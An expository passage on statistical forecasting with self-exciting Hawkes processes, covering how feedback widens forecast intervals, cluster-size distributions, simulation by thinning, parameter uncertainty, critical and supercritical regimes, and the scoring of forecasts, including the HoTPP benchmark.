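At its normal rate of 10 events a month, the running example (μ = 2, n = 0.8, β = 1 per month) is expected to produce 120 events in the coming year. The actual count will typically differ from this by almost four times as much as it would in a Poisson process with the same average. The first calculations below assume that the forecaster knows the parameters exactly, so they include only the uncertainty due to chance.

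### How feedback multiplies chance

In a short time dt, the expected number of events is λdt, where λ is the intensity. The surprise is the actual number minus the expected number. Surprises average zero and are uncorrelated across time, because the intensity already accounts for everything in the history that affects the chance of an event in the next moment.

With feedback, a surprise also changes what follows. An unexpected event at time v before the horizon adds on average

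g(v) = 1 + (n/(1−n))·(1 − e^(−β(1−n)v))

events to the count. These are the event itself and the descendants that arrive before the horizon. (From here on, g means this multiplier and not the faulty forecast of the previous section.) In the running example, g is 1 for an event right at the horizon, 1.7 for an event one month before it and 3.5 for an event five months before it, and it approaches 5 for much earlier events. An expected event that fails to occur lowers the count by the same amount.

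Bacry, Delattre and colleagues (2012), in *Scaling limits for Hawkes processes and application to financial statistics*, proved that the whole gap between the count and its mean is a sum of such surprises, each carried forward through its descendants. A surprise during dt has variance λdt, just as in a Poisson process. Multiplying it by g multiplies its variance by g², and the variances of uncorrelated surprises add up, so

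variance of the count = ∫ g(v)²·x(h − v) dv, with v running from 0 to h

where x is the expected rate from the previous section. Without feedback g is always 1, and the variance equals the expected count. An equation of the same form applies to epidemics.

Early surprises add the most variance to a forecast because their descendants have more time to arrive. In a one-year forecast from the normal rate, surprises in the first month contribute 11 times as much as those in the last month.

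### From one month to five years

The table compares the running example, starting from its normal rate, with a Poisson process that also averages 10 events a month. The relative error is the standard deviation divided by the expected count.

| Horizon | Expected count | Standard deviation with feedback | Standard deviation without feedback | Relative error with feedback | Relative error without feedback |
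|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 44% | 32% |
| 12 months | 120 | 39.7 | 11.0 | 33% | 9% |
| 60 months | 600 | 116 | 24.5 | 19% | 4% |

As the forecast horizon grows, the interval covers a wider range of event counts but narrows relative to the total. Feedback greatly slows this narrowing. The relative error falls to 10% after 10 months for the Poisson process, but takes about 20 years to do so for the running example.

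The variance-to-mean ratio is 1.9 for one month and 13.2 for one year. These are lower than the 3.2 and 15.9 given earlier for monthly and yearly counts in general, because the forecaster here knows the present intensity, while the earlier counts included periods that began in a burst or a lull.

A burst widens the forecast interval, measured in number of events, because more events bring more random variation. From a rate of 30 events a month, the forecast for the coming year is 211 events with a standard deviation of 56. The relative error is 26%, which is smaller than for a forecast from the normal rate. After a long quiet period, when the rate is 2 a month, the forecast is 84 events with a standard deviation of 31, a relative error of 37%.

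With stronger feedback, the relative error can grow for years before it shrinks. At n = 0.95, with the same average of 10 events a month, it is 47% for one month, about 63% for three years and 50% for ten years. Over periods shorter than the relaxation time of 20 months, the number of events descended from each unexpected event grows almost as fast as the expected total.

Unlike that of a running total, the standard deviation of a single month's count levels off as the forecast reaches further ahead. It rises from 4.4 for the coming month to 5.7 for a month far in the future. The effects of surprises fade over time, so only those from the last few months before the target month still matter.

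### Cluster sizes and the long-run spread

Over long periods, almost every cluster that starts also finishes, so the total number of events is the sum of the sizes of many independent clusters. Its spread depends on how much cluster sizes vary.

A cluster consists of its founder and the clusters that the founder's direct offspring start. The number of these offspring has a Poisson distribution with mean n. For a sum of a Poisson number of independent sizes S, the variance is the mean number of terms times the average of S². This gives

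Var(S) = n·(Var(S) + 1/(1−n)²), and so Var(S) = n/(1−n)³

In the running example the variance is 0.8/0.008 = 100. Cluster sizes therefore have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 10.

The same rule applies to the total over a long period, because background events also arrive as a Poisson process. The average of S² is 5² + 100 = 125. Two clusters start each month, so the variance grows by 250 a month while the mean grows by 10. The long-run variance-to-mean ratio is 25, or in general

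1/(1−n)²

This ratio doesn't depend on the kernel's delays, which only determine how long the process takes to approach it. The ratio is 4 at n = 0.5, 100 at n = 0.9 and 400 at n = 0.95.

The full distribution of cluster sizes has a known formula, the Borel distribution, which Privault (2020), in *Recursive computation of the Hawkes cumulants*, uses as the starting point for more general results. The probability that a cluster has k events is

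P(S = k) = e^(−nk)·(nk)^(k−1) / k!

In the running example, about 5% of clusters have more than 20 events. They contain 38% of all events and account for 82% of the long-run variance. One such cluster starts about every ten months, and a year's total depends heavily on whether the year contains none, one or two of them.

A forecast of one item's final size may have no other clusters to average over. A cluster that has just started has an expected size of 5 events, but its 95% forecast interval runs from 1 to 31. The relative error is 200%, and waiting reduces this error only if the forecaster observes how the cluster develops.

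### Why the median is below the mean

Cluster sizes are skewed, with a mean of 5 and a median of 2 in the running example, so totals over a period are skewed too, though less so. Most years have no unusually large cluster and end somewhat below the mean total, while a few end far above it.

The one-year forecast has a mean of 120 events and a median of about 115, and the count falls below the mean about 55% of the time. The 95% interval is roughly 57 to 211. Taking two standard deviations on either side of the mean gives about 41 to 199, which is too low at both ends. The median minimizes the average size of the error, but the mean is the right figure for a budget that has to balance over many years.

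Skewness, the usual measure of lopsidedness, is zero for a symmetric distribution. In the running example it is 0.65 for one month, 0.75 for one year and 0.50 for five years. Privault derived exact formulas for the variance and skewness of a process that has an exponential kernel and starts with no past events, and confirmed them with ten million simulated runs.

The distribution eventually approaches the symmetric normal curve. According to *Functional Limit Theorems for Hawkes Processes* (2024), Hawkes and Oakes were the first to prove this for steady Hawkes processes, assuming a finite mean delay between an event and its direct offspring. Many power-law kernels violate that assumption, but the theorem by Bacry and colleagues still covers them because it requires only that n is below 1. The approach is slow, however. In the running example, the skewness would take about 140 years to fall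 to 0.1.

A higher background rate reduces the relative error without a longer horizon. *Functional central limit theorems for stationary Hawkes processes* (Gao and Zhu, 2016) covers the case where the background rate grows instead of the horizon. A process with a background rate of 200 a month behaves like the sum of 100 independent copies of the running example, so the relative error of its one-year total is 3.3% instead of 33%, with n still at 0.8. A country's total can therefore be much easier to forecast than one town's, provided that the same outside shocks don't hit all the towns at once.

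### The whole distribution from generating functions

The mean, variance and skewness give an approximate interval. O'Brien, Aleta, Moreno and Gleeson (2020) showed how to compute the probability of every possible count, given the event times observed so far.

Their tool is the generating function, which stores a whole distribution in one expression, Σ pₖxᵏ, where pₖ is the probability of k events. The generating function of the sum of two independent counts is the product of their generating functions. This suits a Hawkes process well, since every offspring starts a cluster that develops independently of the others. Let G(t, x) be the generating function for the size of a cluster t time units after its founder. Then

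G(t, x) = x·exp( ∫ φ(w)·(G(t − w, x) − 1) dw ), with w running from 0 to t

The factor x accounts for the founder. The exponential comes from the Poisson distribution of the number of direct offspring. An offspring that arrives after a delay w has time t − w left to produce its own cluster. A computer can solve the equation step by step, starting from G(0, x) = x.

The observed history comes in next. Future background events and the remaining direct offspring of known events arrive as a Poisson process, whose rate the forecaster can calculate from the history. This is the rate that the faulty forecast in the previous section mistook for the total. Call it d(s) at time s from now. Each of these events starts a new cluster, so the generating function for the number of new events by the horizon is

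exp( ∫ d(h − w)·(G(w, x) − 1) dw ), with w running from 0 to h

O'Brien and colleagues extract the probabilities by evaluating this function at points on a circle in the complex plane and applying a fast Fourier transform. They then compute the forecast interval directly from the probabilities. The method works for any kernel and allows the background rate to change over time.

The chance of no events at all is especially simple. If nothing happens, no new event can have offspring, so only the rate d matters. For an exponential kernel the probability is

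exp( −μh − (λ(t) − μ)·(1 − e^(−βh))/β )

In the running example, the chance of a month without events is 13.5% from a rate of 2 and 0.09% from a rate of 10. (The formula printed in the paper has 1 + e^(−βh) where it should have 1 − e^(−βh). With the plus sign, the chance of no events in a period of zero length would be below 100%.)

O'Brien and colleagues tested the method on simulated processes. In one test they generated a single history up to time 10, with n = 0.8, a background rate of 1.5 and an exponential kernel with a mean delay of 3. They then simulated a million continuations up to time 20. The mean and 95% interval of the simulated counts closely matched the calculated ones. The match was equally close in a test with a power-law kernel and n = 0.5.

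They also compared two artificial histories of ten events each, one evenly spaced and one with several events just before the forecast. With n = 0.8 and a background rate of 0.1, their formula gives an expected 6.8 further events by time 20 for the first history and 10.4 for the second. The upper limit of the interval was also higher for the second history. A forecast based only on the number of past events, without their times, would have been the same for both.

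These tests show that the calculation is correct if the model and its parameters are correct, but not that 95% intervals would contain 95% of outcomes for real posts or earthquakes. O'Brien and colleagues note that errors in the estimated parameters limit the accuracy of the predictions.

### Simulating the future by thinning

Simulation gives the same distribution and is easier to adapt to complicated models. A widely used method is thinning, which the statistician Yosihiko Ogata adapted to self-exciting processes in 1981. It proposes too many events and then rejects some at random. For an exponential kernel, the steps are:

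1. Take the current intensity as a ceiling. Between events the intensity can only fall, so it will stay below this ceiling until the next event.
2. Draw a waiting time for a candidate event as if the intensity stayed at the ceiling.
3. Calculate the true intensity at the candidate's time, and accept the candidate with a probability equal to the true intensity divided by the ceiling.
4. If the candidate is accepted, raise the intensity by nβ. Return to the first step and continue until the horizon.

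Suppose the intensity in the running example is 10 and the first candidate comes after 0.1 months. The true intensity has fallen to 9.24 by then, so the forecaster accepts the candidate with 92% probability. An accepted candidate raises the intensity to 10.04. Repeating these steps up to the horizon simulates one possible future. After 10,000 simulations, the forecaster sorts the event counts and takes the 250th from each end as the limits of a 95% interval.

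The forecaster can instead simulate the family tree, generation by generation. Laub and colleagues warn that the algorithm in their 2015 paper generated the offspring of background events but no later generations. Two later publications repeated the error. In the running example, it would lower the average rate from 10 events a month to 3.6. Comparing the simulated average with μ/(1−n) would reveal the error.

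The same simulation can be used to forecast several quantities. In *Bayesian Modelling of Nonstationary Extreme Values Using a Nonparametric Hawkes Process*, for example, each simulated future gives both the number of extreme events and the size of the largest one.

*Forecasting the full distribution of earthquake numbers is fair, robust and better* (2019) points out that even with about five million simulated earthquake catalogues, some possible counts never occur and would receive a probability of zero. The forecaster has to smooth the simulated distribution to give these counts a nonzero probability.

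Some forecasters keep only the mean of the simulations and assume a Poisson distribution around it. For the running example, this would give a one-year interval of about 99 to 142 events, which would contain the actual count only about 42% of the time instead of 95%. The assumption causes little error when the horizon is much shorter than the typical delay between an event and its offspring. Over one day, the variance-to-mean ratio in the running example is 1.03, close to the Poisson value of 1.

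Earthquakes trigger one another much faster. With the power-law kernel used earlier (c = 0.001 day and θ = 0.2), 75% of direct offspring arrive within a day. *High Resolution Long- and Short-Term Earthquake Forecasts for California* (2009) avoids simulation by fitting a separate set of parameters to one-day forecasts, using a Poisson likelihood. This fit can adjust the expected number of earthquakes to account for events that occur during the day, but it can't include the extra spread those events cause.

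### Adding parameter uncertainty

The interval so far accounts only for chance. A "plug-in" interval like this, which treats the estimated parameters as exact, is generally too narrow. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Future Event Counts at Interim Analyses of Time-to-Event Trials* (2026) makes the same point about clinical trials, where the events don't excite one another.

The remedy is to draw the parameters first. In Bayesian statistics, the data turn a prior distribution, which describes what was plausible beforehand, into a posterior distribution, which describes what is plausible now. The forecaster draws one set of values for μ, n and the kernel from the posterior, simulates one future with them, and repeats this many times. The parameters must come from the same draw, because a high n usually goes with a low μ. The spread of the simulated counts then contains both sources of uncertainty:

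total variance = average chance variance + variance of the expected count across the draws

Feedback increases both the chance uncertainty and the error in the estimated rate. Suppose the forecaster has ten years of records from the running example. The ten-year total has a mean of 1,200 and a standard deviation of about 170, so the average rate estimated from it is typically off by 1.4 events a month, or 14%. For a Poisson process, the error would be about 3%. Over a five-year forecast, an error of 1.4 events a month adds up to 85 events. Combining this with the chance uncertainty of 116 events gives a total standard deviation of about 144 and raises the relative error from 19% to 24%.

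An error in the estimated rate doesn't average out over a longer horizon. When the forecast period is as long as the record, parameter uncertainty and chance contribute about equally to the forecast error, and over longer periods parameter uncertainty dominates. In this example, the relative error can't fall below about 14% without more data.

Uncertainty about the branching ratio n also lengthens the forecast's upper tail. The long-run variance-to-mean ratio is 16 if n is 0.75, 25 if n is 0.80, and 44 if n is 0.85.

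Drawing from the posterior can be slow because each evaluation of the likelihood compares all pairs of events. *Bayesian Estimation of the ETAS Model for Earthquake Occurrences* (Ross, 2021) speeds it up by alternating between two steps. The first randomly assigns each earthquake to a parent earthquake or to the background, with probabilities computed from the current parameters. The second draws new parameters given those assignments, which is much easier. For 5,000 earthquakes, getting the equivalent of 200 independent draws of every parameter took less than 18 minutes instead of 76 hours.

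Ross then tested the forecasts on a large earthquake that struck Southern California in July 2019. He fitted the model to 1,120 earthquakes up to and including that one and forecast how many of magnitude 3.5 or more would follow by the end of the year. The actual number, 338, was consistent with the forecast that included parameter uncertainty but not with the much narrower plug-in forecast. This is only one outcome, and a wider interval is always more likely to contain it. Checking whether 95% intervals contain the outcome 95% of the time would require many such tests.

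In a smaller example, a trap in a Polish orchard recorded 215 releases of apple scab spores over 1,416 hours in 2011. *Bayesian Analysis of Covariate-Driven Hawkes Processes with Application in Plant Epidemiology* (2026) models them with a background rate that depends on the weather. The estimate of n is 0.60, with a 95% range from 0.47 to 0.74, so one extra release could lead to between 1.9 and 3.8 releases on average, counting itself.

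To test the model, the researchers fitted it to the first two thirds of the record and simulated the last third by thinning, with 500 draws from the posterior. The observed count stayed inside the 95% band throughout, although the median forecast was slightly too low towards the end. The points along the curve are not independent tests, because a running total that is inside the band one hour will probably still be inside it the next. The simulation also requires the weather for the period it covers, so a grower forecasting next week's releases would have to draw a plausible weather sequence for each run, which would widen the band.

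## When each event triggers one or more others

The forecasts so far relied on n being below 1, where a burst's effect on the expected rate fades. At n = 1 the effect persists, and above 1 it grows and some clusters never end.

### Clusters at n = 1

At n = 1, an event has on average one descendant in every later generation, so the expected cluster size, 1 + 1 + 1 + …, is infinite. Most clusters are still small. Half contain only one or two events, about 8% contain more than 100, and 0.8% contain more than 10,000. The infinite average comes from increasingly large and rare clusters, so the average of a sample keeps rising as the sample grows. Sornette cites an earlier result that the typical total of all clusters grows as the square of the observation period, so doubling the period gives about four times as many events.

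The activity started by one event has a constant expected level but a growing variance, because each generation adds randomness and the process has no tendency to return to a normal level. The number of events in generation k has mean 1 and variance k. In the running example, with n raised to 1 and no background events, a single event produces an expected rate of 1 event a month indefinitely, while the variance of the rate grows by 1 every month. After 100 months, about 98% of these clusters have ended, and the other 2% are producing about 50 events a month on average.

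With the background rate of 2 events a month restored, the expected rate rises by 2 every month. Starting from 10 events a month, it reaches 250 after ten years, with a standard deviation of about 125. The rate has no long-run average to use as a baseline. A burst that raises the present rate by 20 also raises the expected rate by 20 at every future date, although that 20 makes up a smaller and smaller share of the total.

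### Whether a critical process can be steady

Sornette proved that a process at n = 1 can't have settled into a steady state, even if it has been running forever, when background events keep arriving, delays are short and the number of offspring has a finite variance. The chance that a cluster is still active at age u falls only as 1/u. So in the running example, each tenfold extension of the past adds about nine old clusters that are still active today, and an infinite past would add infinitely many.

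A steady state is possible when events average one offspring each, if the number of offspring varies so much that its variance is infinite. Suppose the chance that an event's expected number of offspring exceeds x falls as 1/x^1.5. With short delays, the chance that a cluster survives to age u then falls as 1/u², so only finitely many old clusters remain active. The mean rate is still infinite, so a forecaster would have to use the median and other percentiles.

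In 2001, Brémaud and Massoulié found another kind of steady critical process, with no background events. They raised n towards 1 while lowering the background rate to keep the mean rate fixed, as Kirchner (2017) describes in *A note on critical Hawkes processes*. In the running example, keeping the mean at 10 events a month takes one background event every 10 months at n = 0.99 and one every 100 months at n = 0.999. The clusters then average 100 and 1,000 events, respectively.

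They proved that this leads to a steady process at n = 1 if the kernel's tail falls as 1/u^(1+α), with α between 0 and 0.5. The earthquake kernel used earlier, with θ = 0.2, meets this condition. If the mean delay between an event and its direct offspring is finite, as with an exponential kernel, no such process exists.

The result looks paradoxical because every event's descendants eventually die out and no background events replace them. Kirchner explains that very long delays spread the growing clusters over enough time to fill the growing gaps between background events. With short delays, the clusters become enormous bursts separated by even longer gaps, and in the limit any given month almost certainly contains no events.

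### Why early luck is locked in above n = 1

When n is above 1, the expected rate grows exponentially instead of decaying. With an exponential kernel the growth rate is β(n − 1), so with n = 1.2 the expected rate in the running example would grow at a rate of 0.2 per month and double about every three and a half months.

The effect of chance is easiest to see in the simplest birth process, in which every individual produces new ones at a constant rate r and none ever dies. Starting from k individuals, the expected number after a time h is ke^(rh), and the relative error due to chance is

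√((1 − e^(−rh))/k)

The relative standard deviation rises and then settles at 1/√k. Half of the final relative variance arises while the expected population doubles for the first time, a quarter during the second doubling and an eighth during the third. Later random variation matters little because it averages out over a much larger population.

At a growth rate of 0.5 a year, a population doubles every 1.4 years. If it starts with 100 individuals, the relative error settles at 10%, and the eventual size has a 95% probability of being between 81% and 121% of its expected value. If it starts with one individual, the 95% range is 2.5% to 370%.

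A population that is 20% above expectation after four years will, on average, still be 20% above it after forty. A forecaster who waits four years can therefore observe most of the random variation that affects the population's later size. By then, a population that began with 100 individuals has about 740, and the remaining relative error is only 3.7%. The early history remains useful however far ahead the forecast extends, whereas below n = 1 its effect on the expected rate fades.

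In a Hawkes process, events also lose their influence with time, and some lines of descent die out. At n = 1.2, a single event's cluster has a 69% chance of ending. For an exponential kernel and k events that have all just occurred, the relative error settles at √(n/((n−1)k)). With 100 events and n = 1.2, this is 24%, compared with 10% in the birth process. *Limit theorems for Markovian Hawkes processes with a large initial intensity* (2015) likewise shows that, after rescaling, the deviation from the expected path settles to a single normally distributed value.

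### Why an error in the growth rate compounds

An error in the estimated growth rate causes a forecast error that grows with time. If the rate is 0.5 ± 0.05 a year, the error in the exponent after ten years is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so the forecast could be too high or too low by a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.65. After twenty years the factor is about 2.7.

A population of 100 individuals is expected to grow to about 14,800 after ten years, with a standard deviation of about 1,500 from chance alone. Changing the growth rate by 0.05 lowers the forecast to 9,000 or raises it to 24,500.

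Chance causes most of the forecast error when the starting number is small and the horizon is short. The table shows when uncertainty in the growth rate becomes the larger source of error, again for a rate of 0.5 ± 0.05 a year.

| Starting number | Relative error due to chance, once settled | Time until the growth-rate error is larger |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 6.2 years |
| 100 | 10% | 1.4 years |
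| 1,000 | 3% | 10 weeks |

The forecaster often has to estimate the growth rate from the population being forecast. In the birth process, the relative error of that estimate is about one over the square root of the number of births observed, so after 100 births an estimated rate of 0.5 has an error of about ±0.05. If the population grew from a few individuals, then after about one further doubling this error contributes more to the forecast error than the randomness of future births does, however large the population has become. Halving the error in the growth rate takes four times as many births, or about two more doublings.

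In a Hawkes process with an exponential kernel, an error of Δn in the branching ratio n changes the growth rate by βΔn, where 1/β is the mean delay between an event and the events it directly triggers. If the mean delay is one month and n is known to within 0.05, the forecast event rate can be off by a factor of up to 1.65 in either direction after ten months. If the mean delay is one day, it can be off by that much after ten days.

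Early growth also gives a poor estimate of n. Sornette simulated a process that was temporarily supercritical, with n = 1.40, and estimated n from the growth rate in three successive segments, getting 1.37, 1.38 and 1.40. Using the first estimate to forecast 20 mean delays ahead would make the expected rate too low by a factor of 1.8. The problem is worse near n = 1, where growth is slow and takes longer to distinguish from chance.

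These calculations assume a constant growth rate, but no real process grows exponentially forever. Past growth alone may not show when growth will slow, as with the turning point of an epidemic.

### When large-scale activity becomes predictable

When n is above 1, a large population averages out much of the random variation. At n = 1, whether it does depends on how many clusters survive. In *Hydrodynamic and Stochastic Limits of Space-Time Hawkes Processes*, Gao, Wang and Zhu (2026) proved when this averaging occurs for events that spread through space as well as time.

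In Gao and colleagues' model, each event's offspring occur at random distances from it. The process starts from past events scattered at random over space, and no background events arrive afterwards. They then study ever larger regions over ever longer periods. They follow a region L typical displacements wide for about L² mean delays, because a randomly wandering line of descent needs about L² generations to cross it.

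A rough count explains their result. Only about 2 in every L² clusters survive that long. A region in d dimensions has a volume of L^d, so the number of surviving clusters in it is roughly proportional to

starting density × L^(d−2)

If this number grows without limit as L increases, the activity converges to a smooth, fully predictable profile that spreads out like heat. If it stays constant, the activity remains random at every scale. If it falls towards zero, any given region is almost certainly close to empty at this scale, but rare large clusters keep the average the same as in the predictable case. A correct forecast of the average would then be far too high for nearly every region.

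On a map, where d = 2, the powers of L cancel. With a fixed density of starting events, the activity therefore stays random no matter how large the region is, provided that the horizon lengthens with it. If the horizon is fixed, activity is more predictable in a larger region because it contains more surviving clusters. In three dimensions, a fixed density is enough to make large-scale activity predictable.

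The same three outcomes occur if n is slightly below 1, by an amount comparable to 1/L² (for example, n = 0.99 over 100 mean delays), but the expected activity then also decays slowly. They also occur for power-law kernels with an infinite mean delay, once the period and starting density are rescaled to suit. Events from before the start then keep producing direct offspring throughout the forecast period.

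*Fluctuations, Moderate and Large Deviations about Hydrodynamic Limits of Space-Time Hawkes Processes* (Gao, Wang and Zhu, 2026) measures the randomness that remains in the predictable case. Deviations from the profile are approximately normal, and their relative size is proportional to one over the square root of an effective population, which corresponds to the number of surviving clusters in the rough count. Quadrupling the number of surviving clusters therefore halves the typical relative deviation. The probability of a deviation as large as the profile itself falls exponentially with that number.

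In *Scaling limits for supercritical nearly unstable Hawkes processes*, Liu, Xu and Zhang (2024) also obtained both kinds of limit for non-spatial processes with n just above 1. The rescaled process converges to a deterministic path under one choice of scale and to a random path under another.

In all these theorems, the parameters are assumed to be known. Over 100 mean delays, an error of 0.01 in n changes the expected activity by a factor of about 2.7, even where the activity would be predictable if the parameters were known exactly.

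### How amplified chance differs from chaos

Deterministic chaos also makes long-range forecasts fail, but nothing in it is random. One example starts with a number between 0 and 1, then repeatedly doubles it and drops the whole-number part. The starting number determines the entire sequence, so a forecaster who knew it exactly could predict every later number. However, an error of one millionth doubles at every step and makes the forecast useless after about 20 steps.

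Even perfect knowledge of a self-exciting process's present state is not enough to predict exactly when future events will occur. Two copies of the running example with the same history and parameters will almost certainly have their next events at different times, and their later events will differ too.

When n is below 1, the effect of a small difference in the starting state on the expected rate fades. At n = 1 it stays the same size, and above n = 1 it grows, but only in proportion to the expected rate itself. Two populations that start with 100 and 101 individuals remain 1% apart in expectation, whereas in the chaotic sequence the error grows until it is as large as the whole range of possible values.

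Better measurement therefore helps more in some cases than in others. In the chaotic sequence, halving the error in the starting number extends a useful forecast by one step. With exponential growth, halving the error in the growth rate doubles the time before the forecast is off by a given factor, for example from 10 to 20 years for a factor of 1.65. If the only remaining uncertainty comes from chance, no measurement made today can reduce it, and the forecaster has to wait for the next events.

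## Measuring how far ahead a forecast is useful

The useful horizon of a forecast is the largest horizon at which it still scores better than a baseline. For a steady process, the natural baseline is the long-run average rate. The useful horizon depends on the choice of score and on the smallest improvement that counts.

A simple score for a forecast is its mean squared error, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. Always predicting the long-run average gives an error equal to the variance of the counts. A forecast with an error 40% lower than that is said to explain 40% of the variance.

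### The best achievable result

When the parameters are known, a forecaster can calculate the largest possible improvement without waiting for any outcomes. In the running example (μ = 2, n = 0.8, β = 1 per month), monthly counts have a variance of 32.5. The expected count for the coming month depends on the present intensity and has a variance of 13.1 across all possible histories. The history therefore explains 40% of the variance (13.1/32.5), and the other 60% is chance that no forecaster can remove.

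For a month that starts h months from now, this share shrinks by the factor

e^(−2β(1−n)h)

The 2 appears because the expected excess fades as e^(−β(1−n)h) and the share depends on the square of that excess. In the running example, the share halves about every seven weeks, and it is only 4% for a month that starts half a year ahead.

The table compares processes that all average 10 events a month. The last column assumes that the forecast starts from the normal rate.

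| Branching ratio n | Variance explained, next month | Variance explained, month starting half a year ahead | Standard deviation of a year's total, history unknown | Standard deviation of the coming year's total, history known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Poisson) | 0% | 0% | 11 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 9% | under 0.1% | 20 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 40% | 4% | 44 | 40 |
| 0.95 | 79% | 44% | 110 | 68 |

Stronger feedback makes the history more useful for forecasting, but it also leaves more uncertainty once the history is known. At n = 0.95, knowing the history reduces the standard deviation of the coming year's total from 110 to 68, a far bigger improvement than at n = 0.8. But 68 is still six times the standard deviation for a process without feedback. The process with n = 0.95 is therefore the most predictable of the four when judged by improvement over the baseline, but the least predictable for someone who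 has to plan for next year's total.

With the correct model, the improvement never quite reaches zero, so the useful horizon depends on the cutoff chosen. If a useful forecast must explain at least 5% of a month's variance, the horizon is about 3 weeks at n = 0.5, 5 months at n = 0.8 and 2.3 years at n = 0.95. Small improvements are also hard to detect. A forecast that explains about 4% of the variance has a correlation of 0.19 with the outcome, and it takes roughly 100 independent months to distinguish a correlation that small from chance.

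### How an imperfect model loses to the baseline

A forecast made with estimated parameters can do worse than the baseline. Its expected squared error is larger than the baseline's when the excess it predicts is more than twice the true expected excess.

Suppose the forecaster knows the average rate and the delays in the running example but mistakenly estimates n as 0.9 and the background rate as 1. The forecast then overstates how large a burst's effect is and how slowly it fades. For months that start more than about 5.3 months ahead, the forecast is less accurate than simply predicting the long-run average. The extra error is small, about 2.5% of the variance for a month that starts a year ahead.

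Underestimating n by the same amount does not cause this problem. With n = 0.7 and a background rate of 3, the forecast returns to the average too soon and so loses some of the information in the history, but it still beats the baseline at every horizon. A forecaster unsure of n can therefore protect a long-range forecast by shrinking it towards the average.

### Scoring the whole distribution

The logarithmic score measures the quality of a forecast's spread as well as its expected count, whereas squared error measures only the expected count. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened, and higher is better. On average the true distribution scores highest, so forecasters can't expect to improve their score by claiming more or less certainty than the evidence supports.

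A forecast that is too narrow scores slightly better when the count is close to the mean, but much worse in other years. In the running example, suppose two forecasts for the coming year both have a mean of 120 events, but one is a Poisson distribution and the other has the correct standard deviation of 40. If 120 events occur, the Poisson forecast scores better because it gave that count a probability of 3.6%, compared with about 1% for the other forecast. If 160 occur, which is only one standard deviation above the mean in the correct forecast, the Poisson forecast scores −9.5 and the other scores −5.3, because they gave that count probabilities of less than 0.01% and about 0.5%, respectively.

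For exact event times, the usual measure is the information gain per event. It is the difference between the log-likelihoods of the model and the baseline, divided by the number of events N:

(1/N)·[ Σ log(λ(tᵢ)/m) − ∫ (λ(t) − m) dt ]

where m is the long-run mean rate. With the true parameters, the gain averages about 0.08 in the running example and about 0.4 at n = 0.95. A gain of 0.08 means that the model typically makes each observed event about 8% more probable than the baseline does. Seismologists often report the same comparison for earthquakes as a probability gain.

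This gain describes forecasts updated after every event, so it doesn't measure how well the model forecasts at long horizons. To test a six-month horizon, the forecaster has to replace λ(t) with the expected rate calculated six months earlier. The gain in the running example then drops to about 0.007 per event. This version tests only the forecast rate, so the forecaster has to check the spread of the counts separately.

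### Interval coverage and the Poisson test

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the forecast intervals, and for 95% intervals it should be close to 95%. With 100 independent forecasts, chance alone moves the measured coverage by about two percentage points either way.

Good coverage doesn't show that the history helped. In the running example, a baseline interval calculated from a standard deviation of 44 for the year's total also has the right coverage, but it is wider than necessary. The interval score combines width with accuracy. For a 95% interval, it is the width plus 40 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval, and lower scores are better. The weighted interval score averages this score over intervals with different stated probabilities.

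A common mistake is to test a forecast of clustered events as if the counts followed a Poisson distribution. In the running example, a 95% Poisson interval contains the one-year total only about 42% of the time, so a Poisson test at the 5% level rejects a correct forecast about 58% of the time. At n = 0.95, the test rejects a correct forecast in about three years out of four.

Testing over a longer period makes the problem worse, because the variance-to-mean ratio grows with the period. Over five years, the Poisson test rejects the correct forecast of 600 events about two times in three. The remedy is to compare the count with the forecast's own distribution, for example by finding the share of simulated futures with at least as many events as were observed.

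### The HoTPP benchmark

Researchers usually judge neural networks for forecasting event sequences by how well they predict the next event. *HoTPP Benchmark* (Karpukhin, Shipilov and Savchenko, 2024) tested how well such models forecast a whole stretch of future events, including each event's type and time. Its five datasets cover bank transactions, hospital records (MIMIC-IV), retweets, Amazon reviews and activity on the question site Stack Overflow.

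One of the benchmark's two scores, optimal transport distance, is the smallest total penalty for turning the forecast sequence into the real one. Moving an event adds the length of time it moves, and inserting or deleting an event adds a fixed amount. The score compares only the first 5 or 10 events, so if a model forecasts events too close together, the forecast events being compared cover only the early part of the real sequence.

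Karpukhin and colleagues designed the second score, T-mAP, to avoid this problem. It covers all events within a fixed period. A forecast event counts as correct if it can be paired with a real event of the same type within an allowed time error. The researchers vary the confidence a forecast event needs to be included, and at each level they calculate precision (the share of forecast events that were correct) and recall (the share of real events that were found). The score is the area under the resulting precision-recall curve, averaged over event types.

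The tests compared eight learned models with two simple baselines. One baseline spaces future events by the average gap and assigns their types according to past frequencies. The other also estimates how the frequency of each type varies with time. The table shows the better baseline and the best learned model for each test.

| Dataset | Average events in the forecast period | Transport distance (lower is better): baseline / learned | T-mAP in % (higher is better): baseline / learned |
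|---|---|---|---|
| Transactions | 9.0 | 7.05 / 6.70 | 7.5 / 7.5 |
| MIMIC-IV | 6.6 | 18.9 / 11.5 | 4.2 / 23.7 |
| Retweet | 14.7 | 139 / 158 | 44.6 / 52.2 |
| Amazon | 14.8 | 6.30 / 6.52 | 27.5 / 30.3 |
| Stack Overflow | 12.0 | 13.2 / 13.0 | 14.9 / 15.1 |

Karpukhin and colleagues report that a baseline came first in three of the ten tests and tied with the best models in three others. Their published test scores show only two clear wins, both on transport distance (Retweet and Amazon), and three near-ties. By either count, a baseline beat or roughly matched the best models in about half the tests. The main exception is the hospital data, where many events share a time stamp and follow typical sequences that a network can learn.

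How well a model predicted the next event was a poor guide to how well it forecast longer sequences. On the retweet data, the best T-mAP came from a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines the whole forecast sequence in steps. It predicted the type of the next event correctly 57.7% of the time, compared with about 60% for most of the other learned models.

The benchmark can't show how close any model came to the best achievable result, because nobody knows the true process behind real data. It also includes no classical Hawkes fit, and its forecast periods are short, averaging about 7 to 15 events. In the running example, 15 events take six weeks, well within the relaxation time of five months. If the real processes have similarly long memories, the benchmark tests only a range in which the history should still help.

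### Why a realistic forecast can score badly

Transport distance compares one forecast sequence with one real sequence, which penalizes models that generate realistic random futures. The chance variation in a single simulated future adds to the chance variation in the outcome, so the simulated count has twice the mean squared error of the expected count.

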